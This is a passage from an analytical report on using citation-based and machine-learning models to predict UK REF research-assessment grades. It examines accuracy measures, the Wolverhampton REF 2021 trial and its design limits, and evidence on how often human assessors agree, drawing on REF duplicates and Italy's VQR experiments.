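| Grader | Accuracy | Pearson's correlation | Kappa | Quadratic weighted kappa | Error in money |
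|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 70% | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.59 | +5.4% |
| Always 4* | 50% | undefined | 0 | 0 | +67% |
| One grade too low | 0% | 1 | −0.32 | 0.47 | −79% |
| Random shuffle | 42% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Randomly shuffling grades among one university's articles gives that university exactly the right funding, without using any information about the articles. But shuffling grades across all universities would push each university's average grade towards the national average, so a funder has to check the error at every university separately.

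The funder also divides a fixed sum, so shares matter more than units. If the predictions raised every university's total by 5.4%, no university would gain or lose money. But consistently low grades can change the shares. Suppose a second university has 20 articles at 4*, 70 at 3* and 10 at 2*, worth 37.5 units. The first university's share of the combined total is 62%. If every grade drops by one, the old 3* articles earn nothing and the totals become 12.5 and 5 units. The first university's share then rises to 71%, even though the predicted grades still correlate perfectly with the panel's.

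University size also inflates correlations between totals, Harzing's included, and Traag and Waltman use a simulation to show how strong the effect can be. They gave 1,000 imaginary institutions two quality scores that had nothing to do with each other, then multiplied both by the institution's size. The resulting totals had a correlation of up to 0.7–0.8. They propose looking at the differences directly. If y is a university's result from the panel and ŷ its result from the alternative method, then

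median absolute difference = median of |ŷ − y|

median absolute percentage difference = median of |ŷ − y| / y

They consider the absolute version better for reputation, because a change of three percentage points in the proportion of 4* work matters about equally to everyone. The percentage version is better for money, since losing £10,000 is serious for a department that receives £20,000 and trivial for one that receives £1 million. Correlation can be high even when these differences are large. For biology in REF 2014, the correlation between totals was 0.98, but the median percentage difference was 32%.

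### Which measure for which use

A university choosing which of its articles to submit mainly needs them in the right order, so Spearman's correlation is the natural measure. It stays the same even if every prediction is one grade too low. Three grades give a rather coarse ranking, though, since the model in the example leaves 53 articles tied for first place.

If the model is to grade individual articles, accuracy above the baseline and kappa show how much it improves on guessing, and weighted kappa also reflects the size of the errors. A panel would also want to know how far it can trust a particular grade. The panel agreed on 40 of the 53 articles that the model graded 4*, or 75% (the model's precision for 4*). The model identified 40 of the 50 articles that the panel had graded 4*, or 80% (its sensitivity). It identified only four of the ten articles in the bottom class, which the overall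 accuracy of 70% does not show.

The percentage difference at each university is the most useful figure for allocating money. The average signed error, which *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) reports for exam marks, shows whether predictions are too high or too low on average. It is +0.07 of a grade in the example, and a funder could calculate it separately for large and small universities. The median percentage difference describes a typical university, but half of all universities have a difference at least that large, so the funder also needs to see the largest losses.

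## How well predicted grades matched the panels' grades in REF 2021

In the fields where they were most accurate, the Wolverhampton models gave about seven in ten articles the same grade as the REF 2021 panels. In most of the humanities, they did little or no better than giving every article the most common grade. The main results cover only the articles whose grades were easiest to predict, and parts of the study's design probably made the models look slightly more accurate than they would be in use.

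### The forerunner on REF 2014 grades

The largest earlier attempt was a 2015 analysis of REF 2014 grades by statisticians at the English funding council. It covered 78% of the outputs and used 17 indicators, including citation counts, journal citation rates, numbers of authors and countries, and altmetrics (counts of online attention, such as saves in reference software). According to Thelwall and colleagues, the correlations between single indicators and grades were below 0.4 overall, even for the oldest outputs, which had the most time to gather citations. The correlations were strongest in Clinical Medicine and in Economics and Econometrics, and weak in the arts and humanities.

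The statisticians also combined several indicators in a logistic regression, a formula that estimates the probability that an output is 4*. They reported which indicators contributed to the formula, but not how much better it did than the best single indicator. They also had no separate test set, so their analysis couldn't show whether many weak indicators together could predict the grade of an article the model had never seen. The Wolverhampton team set out to test this.

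### Which articles the team kept

The team started with 148,977 provisional grades and reported its main results for 84,966 articles.

| Step | Articles left |
|---|---|
| Grades supplied by the funding bodies | 148,977 |
| Keep articles found in Scopus, published 2014–2020 | 134,215 |
| Remove articles graded 0 | 134,031 |
| Keep one copy of each article within a UoA | 122,331 |
| Remove articles from 2019 and 2020 | 87,739 |
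| Remove articles with abstracts under 500 characters | 84,966 |

Nearly all these steps make prediction easier. An article missing from Scopus has no citation data for the model to use. The missing articles also tended to have lower grades, as Scopus lacked 31% of the 1* articles but only 7.5% of the 4* articles. The few articles graded 0 were mostly anomalies. In some cases the panel gave an article 4* for one author and 0 for another, apparently because it did not accept that the second had contributed enough, which the model could not have predicted from its inputs.

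The largest cut removed 34,592 articles from 2019 and 2020 because their citation data was weak. Articles with very short abstracts were often letters or guidelines, whose grades follow different patterns from those of ordinary articles.

About a quarter of the outputs were copies of an article that more than one author had submitted. The team kept one copy per UoA and gave it the median grade. This made the test harder and fairer, because a model could otherwise have done well by matching copies across the training and test sets.

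The remaining articles make up 57% of those supplied, or about 63% if a prediction for a duplicated article applies to all its copies. Panels would still have to read everything else. The team downloaded the citation data in January and February 2021, when the panels were originally due to start work, so the models used only citations that would have been available to a live system.

### Inputs and methods

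The team tested three sets of inputs so that universities and funders could judge whether any extra accuracy justified using the more controversial ones. The first set has nine indicators. Four are the article's citation score and its numbers of authors, institutions and countries. Three describe the authors' record: how many articles the first author published during the REF period, how often others cited those articles on average, and the highest such average for any of the authors. The last two are the article's length in pages and the readability of its abstract.

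The citation score is a refinement of a simple ratio to the field average. If c is the number of citations, then

citation score = ln(1 + c) / average of ln(1 + c) for the same field and year

The logarithm (ln) stops a few highly cited articles from dominating the average. An article with 30 citations has a logged count of ln(1 + 30), or about 3.4. If the average logged count for its field and year is 1.7, its score is 3.4 / 1.7 = 2. A score of 1 always means average for the field and year.

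The second set adds the journal's citation rate. The third adds 990 journal names and words or short phrases from the article's title, abstract and keywords, for a total of 1,000 inputs. There were hundreds of thousands of possible words and phrases, so the team used a statistical test on each training set to pick those that best separated the grades.

In most UoAs the third set gave the best predictions and the first set the worst, but the differences were fairly small. In Chemistry the nine indicators alone did best, and in Physics they did as well as all 1,000 inputs. A funder that objected to journal data could therefore leave it out in these two fields and lose little accuracy.

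The team tried 32 methods: 13 classifiers, a version of each that used the order of the grades, and six kinds of regression. An ordinary classifier treats 2*, 3* and 4* as unrelated labels. The ordered version predicts whether the article is 4* and whether it is at least 3*, then combines the two predictions. The regressions predict a number, which the team rounded to the nearest class.

Random forests and two forms of gradient boosting did best, whether or not they took the order of the grades into account. Both methods combine many decision trees, but gradient boosting adds them one at a time and fits each new tree to the remaining errors.

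The team trained each method on 10%, 25% or 50% of the articles and tested it on the rest. Researchers often train on 90%, but a panel that had already graded 90% of its articles would save little work by predicting the rest. Larger training shares gave better predictions, though again the differences were fairly small. The team used ten random splits for each combination of method, subject, years and inputs, and built more than 600,000 models.

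Thelwall and colleagues did not test some more powerful methods. They judged that they had too little data for deep learning, which uses large neural networks. They also did not use SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers that turns text into numbers reflecting the meaning of words in context, and they call this the most important omission. They preferred inputs they could inspect and planned to try SciBERT afterwards, but they had the grades for only two months and spent most of that time cleaning and matching data and fixing problems.

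The researchers obtained the full text of 36,790 of the articles, but used it only to count words, characters, figures and tables. Accuracy fell slightly, probably in part because there were fewer articles to train on. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how well a system could grade articles if it processed their full text.

### Accuracy by field

The team's best result, 72% accuracy or 42% above the baseline, came from Chemistry. Rearranging the formula gives the baseline itself:

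baseline = (0.72 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.52

Giving every chemistry article the most common grade would have been right about 52% of the time. Even in the field where it did best, the model gave the wrong grade to more than a quarter of the articles.

Economics and Econometrics also reached 72%, but with a smaller gain, so its baseline must have been higher. In Engineering, the model was right for more than 60% of articles, only slightly better than guessing. Baselines ranged from 42% to 59% across UoAs and years.

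Prediction accuracy was at least 30% above the baseline in seven UoAs: Clinical Medicine, Public Health, Biological Sciences, Earth Systems, Chemistry, Physics, and Economics and Econometrics. It was less than 10% above the baseline in every arts and humanities UoA. The lowest raw accuracy was 46%, in Education. Thelwall and colleagues concluded that predictions probably have no value in 18 of the 34 UoAs.

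The correlations between predicted and panel grades follow a similar pattern. The table gives a selection, for models trained on half of the articles.

| UoA | Articles, 2014–18 | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical Medicine | 7,274 | 0.56 | 0.54 to 0.58 |
| Economics and Econometrics | 1,083 | 0.51 | 0.45 to 0.57 |
| Chemistry | 2,314 | 0.51 | 0.46 to 0.55 |
| Physics | 3,617 | 0.47 | 0.44 to 0.51 |
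| Business and Management Studies | 7,535 | 0.35 | 0.33 to 0.38 |
| Mathematical Sciences | 3,159 | 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Engineering | 12,511 | 0.27 | 0.25 to 0.29 |
| Education | 2,081 | 0.26 | 0.20 to 0.32 |
| Law | 1,166 | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| History | 583 | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.25 |
| Philosophy | 426 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.20 |
| Art and Design | 665 | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 |

The highest correlation, 0.56, accounts for about a third of the variation in grades (0.56² ≈ 0.32). In seven of the nine arts and humanities UoAs with a model, the correlation's confidence interval includes zero, so there may be no relationship. The tenth arts and humanities UoA, Classics, had 56 suitable articles, too few to build a model.

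A shortage of data explains part of this. The ten arts and humanities UoAs had about 4,100 suitable articles in total, a third as many as Engineering, and across all UoAs the models tended to do better where they had more articles. But Economics and Econometrics trained on only 541 articles and did far better than Engineering, which trained on 6,255. Law had slightly more articles than Economics, but its correlation was only 0.10. More articles would probably help in Philosophy or Art and Design, but these comparisons suggest that the inputs carry much less information about grades in some fields.

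It is also unclear how much better the large set of inputs predicted grades than one good indicator would. For articles published in 2008, the 2015 analysis found that the journal's citation rate alone had a correlation with REF 2014 grades of 0.67 in Economics and Econometrics, 0.55 in Biological Sciences, 0.52 in Clinical Medicine and 0.50 in Chemistry. The 2021 models' correlations were 0.51, 0.51, 0.56 and 0.51, in the same order. The comparison is rough, because the exercises differed and the earlier figures are rank correlations for a finely graded indicator, while the models could choose only among three grades. Still, it does not suggest that using 1,000 inputs brought a large improvement.

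To understand the errors in the five most predictable UoAs, the team examined 500 articles whose predicted grades had a high prediction probability but did not match the panel's. Some were medical ethics papers, which may earn respect in their field without many citations. Others were publishing guidelines written by large committees. These attract many citations, but a panel might not consider them substantial research. There were also large clinical studies with negative results. The team lacked expertise in these subjects and was rarely sure why the grades differed.

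Some errors may have arisen because panel members rounded borderline grades up or down at random, which no model could predict. A focus group participant said that members might do this with a set of borderline outputs from one university so that the university's overall profile came out right.

### Three ways to replace some of the reading

Chemistry, with 2,314 suitable articles, shows how the team's three schemes for partial automation would work.

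In the first scheme, the panel reads a random half of these articles, along with all the unsuitable ones, and the model grades the other 1,157. At 72% accuracy, about 324 of its grades would differ from the panel's. Across the eight UoAs where accuracy was between 65% and 72%, the model would have replaced 12,639 reviews, but roughly 3,500 to 4,400 of its grades would have differed from the panels'.

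The second scheme uses the prediction probabilities. In Chemistry, the panel reads a quarter of the articles (578), and the model predicts grades for the other 1,736. The team sorts these predictions from most to least certain and keeps as many of the most certain as it can while 85% of those kept are correct. It chose 85% as a rough match for its best guess at how often human graders would agree. At this threshold, the team keeps 402 predicted grades, about 60 of them wrong, and the panel reads the remaining 1,334 articles. The same procedure saves 2,879 reviews across the 12 most promising UoAs. A 90% threshold would save 1,385, and a 95% threshold would save 582.

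Active learning, the third scheme, also changes which articles the panel reads. The panel first reads a random tenth of the articles, then reads further batches of a tenth, each made up of the articles whose predicted grades are least certain. The team retrains the model after each batch, and the process continues until the remaining predictions are at least 85% accurate. The panel therefore spends less time on easy articles, and the model may learn more from the difficult ones.

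In Chemistry, the process stopped after the panel had read 70% of the articles, which left 697 for the model. Clinical Medicine stopped at 80%, and five other UoAs stopped at 90%. The remaining five never reached the threshold, so their panels would have had to read every article.

| Scheme | Chemistry articles the model grades | Expected mismatches in Chemistry | Reviews saved in all UoAs | Share of all REF journal articles |
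|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a fixed half | 1,157 | about 324 | 12,639 | 9.3% |
| Keep only the surest predictions | 402 | about 60 | 2,879 | 2.1% |
| Active learning | 697 | about 104 | 3,688 | 2.7% |

(The percentages count every copy of a duplicated article.)

Thelwall and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of at least 97.2% for active learning in the UoAs where it worked. This figure is high mainly because every article the panel read counts as correct, so it would be close to 100% for any scheme in which the model graded very few articles.

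The time saved would probably be less than 2.7%. Panel members pointed out that the articles a model can grade reliably are likely to be ones that an expert can grade quickly. They also expected the repeated rounds to cause trouble. Software might select a batch that did not suit the expertise of the available readers, and many readers needed their full allocation at the start so they could plan their summer.

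### How far the design supports the figures

Splitting the articles at random is a sensible way to test these schemes. In each scheme, a model predicts grades for the articles a panel hasn't graded, so the training and test articles should come from the same panel and the same years. But the team used grades from March 2022, near the end of the exercise, when panels had spent months discussing and adjusting their standards. A live system would have to learn from earlier grades. One objection in the focus groups was that early grades had needed substantial calibration and that, in at least two UoAs, reviewers had rarely used the extremes of the scale at first. This problem would affect active learning most, because it begins after the panel has read only a tenth of the articles.

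Another problem is that checking the 85% threshold required the panel's grades. In the second scheme, the team ordered the articles by prediction probability but used the panel's grades to decide where to stop. Active learning also stopped when a comparison with the panel's grades showed that the remaining predictions were good enough. In a real exercise, the grades for those remaining articles would not exist, because the purpose of the scheme is to spare the panel from reading them.

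A panel could rely on the model's own probabilities instead. The team found them too high in small datasets but slightly too low in the larger ones that supplied most of the predictions, so relying on them might do little harm. Or the panel could check a random sample. In Earth Systems, active learning left 284 articles for the model to grade. By reading 100 of them, the panel could estimate the model's accuracy to within about six percentage points, but that would be more than a third of the reading the model had saved.

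The results are also somewhat optimistic because the team chose the best method for each UoA after seeing how they all performed on the test articles. With 32 methods, one may come first partly by luck. Thelwall and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small, because six methods had similar accuracy and each figure is an average over ten splits. That seems right for the large science UoAs, but in Theology each test set had only about 53 articles, so a small apparent gain over the baseline may be due to chance.

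The number of reviews saved is less stable than the accuracy because a UoA's articles count towards the total only if it reaches the 85% threshold. With the second-best method for active learning, Earth Systems would have missed the threshold, reducing the total by 284 articles. Increasing the inputs from 1,000 to 2,000 reduced the total from 3,688 to 2,911, while increasing them to 5,000 raised it to 3,911, although the accuracy curves barely changed. It is therefore safer to say that active learning could have replaced around 3,000 to 4,000 reviews than to rely on the exact figure.

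These results don't show how well a model would predict grades in a later exercise. The closest test trained models on articles from 2014 and applied them to articles from each later year. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell somewhat for the first two to four years, then dropped clearly for the last three. Weak citation data for recent articles probably explains some of the drop, but topics, methods and journals also change. For example, "Covid-19" in an abstract might suggest highly valued work in 2020 but outdated work a few years later.

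Even this test probably understates the problem, because the same panels graded all the articles in one exercise, and grades can shift between exercises. Thelwall and colleagues cite a 60% increase in 4* journal articles between REF 2014 and REF 2021, which a model trained on the earlier grades could not have predicted. They recommend training new models on new grades for each exercise.

Nobody can now check these points on the original data. The team had to delete the grades before 10 May 2022, and everyone else who had handled them in the exercise had to confirm that they had done the same. The computer code is public, but it is of limited use without the grades. An anonymised dataset seems impossible, because a title or abstract identifies an article, and sometimes a citation count does too. This rules out reanalysing the 2021 grades with SciBERT or a newer language model, as well as a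 search for mistakes in the matching. (One of the 500 articles that the team examined had the wrong Scopus record.)

### A test that would settle the matter

The pilot that the team recommended for the next exercise would be decisive only if it corrected the weaknesses above. Before the panels started, the researchers would publish the inputs, the method for each UoA and the rule for choosing which predictions to keep. They would train the models only on grades given by a fixed date partway through the exercise, then record final predictions for every remaining article, including recent articles and those missing from Scopus. The panels would grade everything as usual without seeing the predictions.

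The comparison at the end would show, for each UoA, how many predictions the rule kept and how many of those matched the final grades. It should include a simple model with only a few citation indicators, to show whether the complicated model was worth building. A second group of experts should also grade a random sample independently, because 85% agreement with a panel means little until the rate of agreement between two panels has been measured. The funding bodies would need to keep the grades in a secure facility where other researchers could rerun the analysis and try new methods, instead of having everyone delete them.

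If the kept predictions reached 85% accuracy in Chemistry or Clinical Medicine under these conditions, the test would fairly support using them to save some reading in those fields. If they fell well short, the 2021 figures would seem to depend on late grades and a threshold that no live exercise could apply. There is little reason to repeat the test in Philosophy or Art and Design with the same kinds of inputs.

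## How far human assessors agree with one another

The Wolverhampton team's 85% threshold rested on a guess about how often human graders agree. A model that agrees with a Chemistry panel on 72% of articles is nearly as good as a second panel that would agree on 75%, but much worse than one that would agree on 95%. Traag and Waltman looked for a measure of this agreement in the REF and found that nobody had published one. The best available evidence comes from articles that more than one author submitted to REF 2021 and from two Italian experiments in which pairs of reviewers graded the same articles.

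### Articles submitted more than once

Thelwall and colleagues left out grades of 0 and calculated how often the grades for two copies of the same article matched.

| Two grades for the same article | Share that match |
|---|---|
| Any two | 79.8% |
| From the same UoA | 98.9% |
| From the same UoA, Archaeology only | 86.4% |
| From different UoAs | 58.9% |
| From different UoAs, projected for articles submitted only once | about 53% |

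(The team's summary rounds the Archaeology figure to 86% and gives the last one as 54%.)

The 98.9% agreement rate is too high for the copies all to have been graded independently. Peer reviewers often disagree about journal articles, and a panel could easily give a borderline article either 3* or 4*. Yet in Business and Management Studies, the grades matched for all 2,112 articles with more than one copy. The team concluded that many panels had either compared the copies and removed any differences in grade, or graded the article once and used that grade for every copy. This treats the universities fairly, but it means the duplicates provide almost no evidence of how often two sets of readers would agree.

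To get round this, the team excluded UoAs where agreement was so high that the panel had probably checked its grades for consistency. From the rest, it chose Archaeology, which had the most duplicates. The grades matched for 38 of 44 articles, or 86.4%. Thelwall and colleagues call this a weak estimate, and it may be weaker than they suggest. With 44 articles, the 95% confidence interval is about 73% to 94%. Three other UoAs had agreement below 95%, and including their articles lowers agreement to 83% across 108 articles. The Archaeology panel may also have aligned some of its grades, in which case independent agreement would be lower. But the estimate could be too low, because the method excludes any UoA whose readers independently agreed more than 95% of the time.

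The 85% threshold mattered in sciences such as Chemistry, where duplicates give no usable estimate of human agreement. Taking that threshold from Archaeology is odd, because the team lists Archaeology among the fields where predictions probably have no value.

Grades from different UoAs were probably closer to independent, although a panel could ask another for advice on interdisciplinary work. These grades matched 58.9% of the time. Articles submitted more often tended to get more consistent grades, so the team extended the trend back to articles submitted once and estimated 53% or 54% agreement for an ordinary article that happened to go to a different but suitable UoA.

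This level of agreement between panels is very low. The baselines in the trial ranged from 42% to 59%, so using another panel's grade seems to be little better than giving every article the same grade. But Thelwall and colleagues point out that different units of assessment may legitimately use different criteria. A study of what a vaccination programme costs might be very useful to public health researchers but use only routine economics, so two panels could give it different grades without either making a mistake.

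The two estimates of agreement, 86% and 54%, are far apart. If both sets of graders used the three classes in the proportions that Main Panel B did in 2021 (38%, 53% and 9%), they would agree on 43% of articles by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would then be about 0.75 for the higher estimate and about 0.19 for the lower. The Chemistry model's accuracy of 72% lies between the two estimates, so these figures don't establish whether it did better or worse than a second Chemistry panel would have done.

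### Why a model can beat a second reader

The agreement that any outside system can reach with reviewers has an upper bound, which is higher than the rate at which two reviewers agree with each other. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) instead describes the low agreement between reviewers as the upper bound.

If every article has a correct grade, and two panels each find it 90% of the time and otherwise err at random, both will give the correct grade to 81% of articles. They will agree slightly more often because they will sometimes make the same mistake. A model that always gave the correct grade would match each panel 90% of the time. Similarly, the highest correlation a model could have with a reviewer's scores is the square root of the correlation between two reviewers. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.36, a perfect model would correlate with each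 of them at 0.6.

A model can agree with people more closely than they agree with one another. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports an example from ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. For each of 504 papers, the researchers compared one reviewer's score with the average of the other reviewers' scores and measured agreement on a scale where 1 means no difference. The individual reviewers scored 0.835. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an LLM, scored 0.882 against the same averages, but two other LLMs scored 0.811 and 0.791.

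This doesn't show that the LLM was the better judge. Suppose three reviewers give a paper 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Holding out each reviewer in turn gives an average score of 0.8 on this measure. A grader that gives every paper 0.6 would score 0.93 on this paper without reading it, because it avoids the extremes. The researchers also caution that LLMs may agree with people and still have a systematic bias in how they respond to writing style.

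A fair test therefore has to score the model and the second reader against the same target. It also needs a baseline, because a safe guess can score higher than a careful reader who judges independently.

### How Italy came to grade articles twice

Italy's national exercise is the VQR (*Valutazione della Qualità della Ricerca*, or evaluation of research quality). In the rounds for 2004–2010 and 2011–2014, panels in the sciences, engineering and medicine graded most articles with a formula based on citations and journal impact. If an article had many citations but appeared in a little-cited journal, or had few citations but appeared in a highly cited one, the formula gave no grade and the article went to reviewers.

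In those cases, two panel members chose two anonymous reviewers, read their reports and agreed on a final grade. Reviewers also graded books, chapters, articles in journals the databases did not cover, and nearly everything in the humanities and social sciences. Economics and Statistics was an exception, because its panel graded articles using its own ranking of journals.

A university's result could therefore mix grades from the formula with grades from reviewers. To justify this, the evaluation agency, ANVUR, used a random sample of 9,199 articles, about a tenth of those in the first round. It drew a similar sample of 7,667 in the second. ANVUR sent each sampled article to two reviewers whether or not the formula had produced a grade, which let researchers compare the formula with the reviewers' final grade, and one reviewer with the other.

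The table shows the weighted kappas that Baccini and colleagues calculated from the raw data, using the agency's weights. The formula columns exclude articles the formula could not grade.

| Field | Formula and reviewers, 2004–10 | Two reviewers, 2004–10 | Formula and reviewers, 2011–14 | Two reviewers, 2011–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and Informatics | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Physics | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
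| Chemistry | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Earth Sciences | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Biology | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Medicine | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Agricultural and Veterinary Sciences | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Civil Engineering | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Industrial and Information Engineering | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Psychology | – | – | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Economics and Statistics | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
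| All fields | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Baccini and colleagues cite a guideline that calls a kappa up to 0.20 "poor" and one up to 0.40 "weak". Outside Economics and Statistics, every figure in the table is poor or weak by this guideline. The two reviewers of a medical article agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance, even though most of those articles were easy for the formula to grade.

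Agreement fell between rounds, probably in part because the grading scale went from four grades to five. The second experiment also took place after the real exercise ended, so reviewers knew that their grades would not count, and some refused to take part. The agency lacked reviews for 503 articles, 231 of them in Medicine. Baccini and colleagues showed that the missing reviews were spread too unevenly across fields to be due to chance, so the second round's figures are less trustworthy.

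Agreement was higher in Economics and Statistics in the first round partly because reviewers there knew the panel's ranking of journals, and knew that every article they received belonged to the experiment. When the field followed the same procedure as the others in the second round, its kappa between ranking and reviewers fell from 0.54 to 0.31, a much larger drop than in any other field. Baccini and colleagues suspect that the ranking also made the two reviewers agree more with each other. The evidence for that is weaker, because agreement between reviewers fell by about as much in Mathematics and Informatics. Still, reviewers who follow the same journal ranking can agree without having judged the articles well.

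### What the Italian results support

In *Evaluating scientific research in Italy*, Ancaiani, Anfossi and colleagues (2015) defended the agency's method. They noted that the formula generally agreed with the reviewers' combined grade more closely than the reviewers agreed with each other. They concluded that combining the formula with peer review could be more reliable than the usual practice of combining several reviewers' judgments.

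Baccini and De Nicolao considered the kappas poor and replied that the agency's conclusion should be reversed. *A letter on Ancaiani et al. 'Evaluating scientific research in Italy'* (Baccini and De Nicolao, 2017) put the kappas at 0.07 to 0.15 for the whole sample, including articles for which the formula gave no clear result. The agency released the raw data in 2019, and their later analysis with Barabesi, which counted these articles as disagreements, found kappas of 0.13 to 0.24 outside Economics and Statistics.

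Baccini and colleagues also say that the agency's comparison with pairs of reviewers fails when the estimates are done properly. Their tables support this only if the articles the formula left undecided count as disagreements. With those articles excluded, the formula had a higher kappa than the pairs of reviewers in eight of the ten fields in the first round, and in four of those eight the confidence intervals do not overlap. The agency was therefore right about the numbers, at least for articles its formula could grade.

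The agency's conclusion does not follow from the numbers, though, because the comparison favours the formula. The agency compared the formula with a final grade based on two reviewers, but each reviewer with only one other. A grade based on two opinions usually contains less error than a grade based on one, so it is easier to match.

Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo (2020), in *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level*, removed this advantage. (Malgarini and Sarlo work for the agency.) They used 4,560 articles from the second sample, submitted by 78 universities. Each reviewer had marked originality, rigour and impact from 1 to 10, for a total between 3 and 30. For each article, the researchers picked one reviewer at random as the target. They then measured how far the target's total was from the other reviewer's total and from a score predicted from citations or journal data.

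For single articles, the median difference was about three points, both between two reviewers and between a reviewer and the results from citations and journal data. This is better evidence for the agency's side than its own kappas, but three points is hard to interpret without a baseline. If most totals lie in a narrow band, giving every article the average total might come almost as close.

The differences were smaller when the researchers averaged the scores for each university, and in most fields the metrics again did about as well as a second reviewer. The clearest exception was physics, where the median difference for a university's average was 1.9 points with citations and 1 point with a second set of reviewers. Physics was also one of the fields where the Wolverhampton models did best, so a model can look good in a field partly because people agree more there. The reviewers worked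 alone, and Traag and colleagues expect that groups of reviewers would agree more closely, which would set a higher standard for the metrics.

*Have you read this?* applied the Italian formula to the work submitted to the UK's REF 2014 and found a correlation of 0.9997 with the funding that institutions received. Like Harzing's 0.97, this is a correlation between totals, so it provides little evidence of whether the formula and the panels agreed on individual articles.

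In the first round of Italy's assessment, reviewers agreed less about the articles the formula could not grade (a kappa of 0.19) than about the others (0.28), and in Chemistry they hardly agreed at all about the former (0.03). The gap was smaller in the second round, and in some fields it was reversed. If articles that are hard for software tend to be hard for people, then people probably agree more than usual on the articles a model is surest about. The Wolverhampton team applied its 85% threshold to those articles. If two panels agree on 86% of all articles, they might agree on 95% of the easy ones, which supports the focus group members who wanted a higher threshold.

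Italian reviewers also gave lower grades on average than the formula did. In the first round, the formula was inconclusive for 0.9% to 26.5% of articles, depending on the field, and these went to reviewers. Fields with more peer review tended to have lower average scores, and Baccini and colleagues argue that the choice of method may have caused some of this difference. If the REF mixed predicted grades with panel grades, it would have to check that neither method gave higher grades to work of the same quality, because otherwise a university's result would depend on how many of its articles the model graded.

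### Noise or different merits

If an article has one true level of quality and reviewers measure it badly, their disagreement is mostly noise. A reviewer who gives an article 3* might have given it 4* a month later. In that case, replacing one reviewer with an equally noisy model would barely reduce the accuracy of the grades.

Extra readers also help. If the scores of two single reviewers correlate at r, and their errors are independent, the averages of two groups of k reviewers correlate at

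kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If individual reviewers' scores correlate at 0.25, the average scores of pairs of reviewers would correlate at 0.40, and those of groups of five at about 0.63. In the REF, several panel members read an article and the whole panel approves the grade. Two REF panels should therefore agree more often than two Italian reviewers did, so the Italian kappas are not a direct ceiling for the REF.

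Alternatively, reviewers may disagree because they see different merits. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* finds that disagreement in grant review is often systematic, with reviewers emphasising different aspects of a proposal. Suppose a clinical trial has excellent methods but tests an obvious idea. A statistician might give it 4* for its rigour, while a clinician gives it 2* because the result will change nothing. Both points are valid, and after discussing them the reviewers may settle on a grade that takes both into account. A predictor of the Wolverhampton kind learns from the final grade without any record of those reasons, so it may learn how panels usually grade clinical trials, but it can't identify what the clinician noticed about this one.

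The evidence fits both accounts. The low agreement between UoAs suggests that people from different fields value different things, but it can't be compared with agreement within a UoA, because panels aligned those grades. Italian reviewers may have disagreed about articles with conflicting indicators because the articles had mixed merits or were just of middling quality. The separate Italian marks for originality, rigour and impact could help distinguish the two accounts. If reviewers differ mostly in how they weight the criteria, they should agree more on the separate marks than on an overall grade. Traag and colleagues added the three marks together, so their results can't test this.

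Both accounts are probably partly right. But even if disagreement were entirely noise, a model with the same error rate as a human reader could still be less fair, because it tends to repeat the same mistake, while a careless reader makes different mistakes on different articles. If a model grades medical ethics papers too low because they attract few citations, it will do so for every university that submits them.

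Agreement can also come from a shared bias. Traag and colleagues note that an article's journal or citations may influence reviewers, and that peer review adds little if reviewers do little more than translate this information into grades. In that case, people and models would agree closely, and their agreement would be a reason to doubt the reviewers.

### What blind double grading in a REF would show

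Traag and Waltman recommended that the organisers of REF 2021 measure how much the results depended on who graded the outputs, ideally by repeating the review independently. The only such evidence from REF 2021 comes from outputs that were submitted more than once. Traag and Waltman had no data on how uncertain the grades were, so they had to assume a level of uncertainty. In their model, a second review of REF 2014 with different experts would have changed a typical university's number of 4* outputs by 10% to 15% in many fields. The real change could be larger or smaller, since the result depends on the assumed uncertainty.

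In the pilot proposed earlier, a second group of experts would independently grade a random sample of articles. For a fair comparison, that group would need the same training as the panel. Each reader in both groups would record a grade before any discussion. Each group would then discuss the articles and decide its final grades as usual.

The final grades would show the upper limit on model accuracy for each UoA, which is currently unknown. If two Chemistry panels agreed on 95% of articles, a threshold of 85% would be too low. If they agreed on 70%, the Chemistry model's 72% would look respectable, and the result would show that many REF grades depend on who reads the article. The grades would also show how many disagreements fall between 3* and 4*, where most of the money is at stake.

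Grades recorded before discussion would help to show whether assessors disagree because of noise or because they see different merits in an article. The two panels' final grades alone would not show this, because panels should agree better than single readers in either case. Researchers could average each panel's first grades and check whether the final grades match better than these averages do. If so, discussion has done something that averaging can't, although dominant members or a shared preference for famous journals could produce the same effect. Some readers could also regrade a few articles months later without their notes. If they disagreed with their own earlier grades about as often as with a colleague's, noise would be the better explanation.

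By grading 400 articles twice, a UoA could estimate an agreement rate of around 85% to within about 3.5 percentage points. Doing this in the 12 UoAs that the Wolverhampton team found most promising would require 4,800 extra reviews, more than the 3,688 that active learning would have saved in REF 2021. But the organisers would not need to repeat the whole experiment in every round, and they could start with less work by using articles that were submitted more than once. Panels could send the copies of an article to different readers and record both grades before anyone compared them. They could still align the grades afterwards, and no university would be treated differently. Articles with several submitting authors aren't typical, so this would not replace a random sample.

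## Whether errors cancel out in a university's results and funding

Harzing expects many of the errors in single articles' predicted grades to cancel out in a university's total, which determines its funding. Thelwall and colleagues tested this in the REF 2021 trial by adding up the predicted grades for each university. Many errors did cancel out, especially in large submissions. But some of the error consistently moved funding from high-scoring departments to low-scoring ones, and this kind of error doesn't shrink as submissions get larger.

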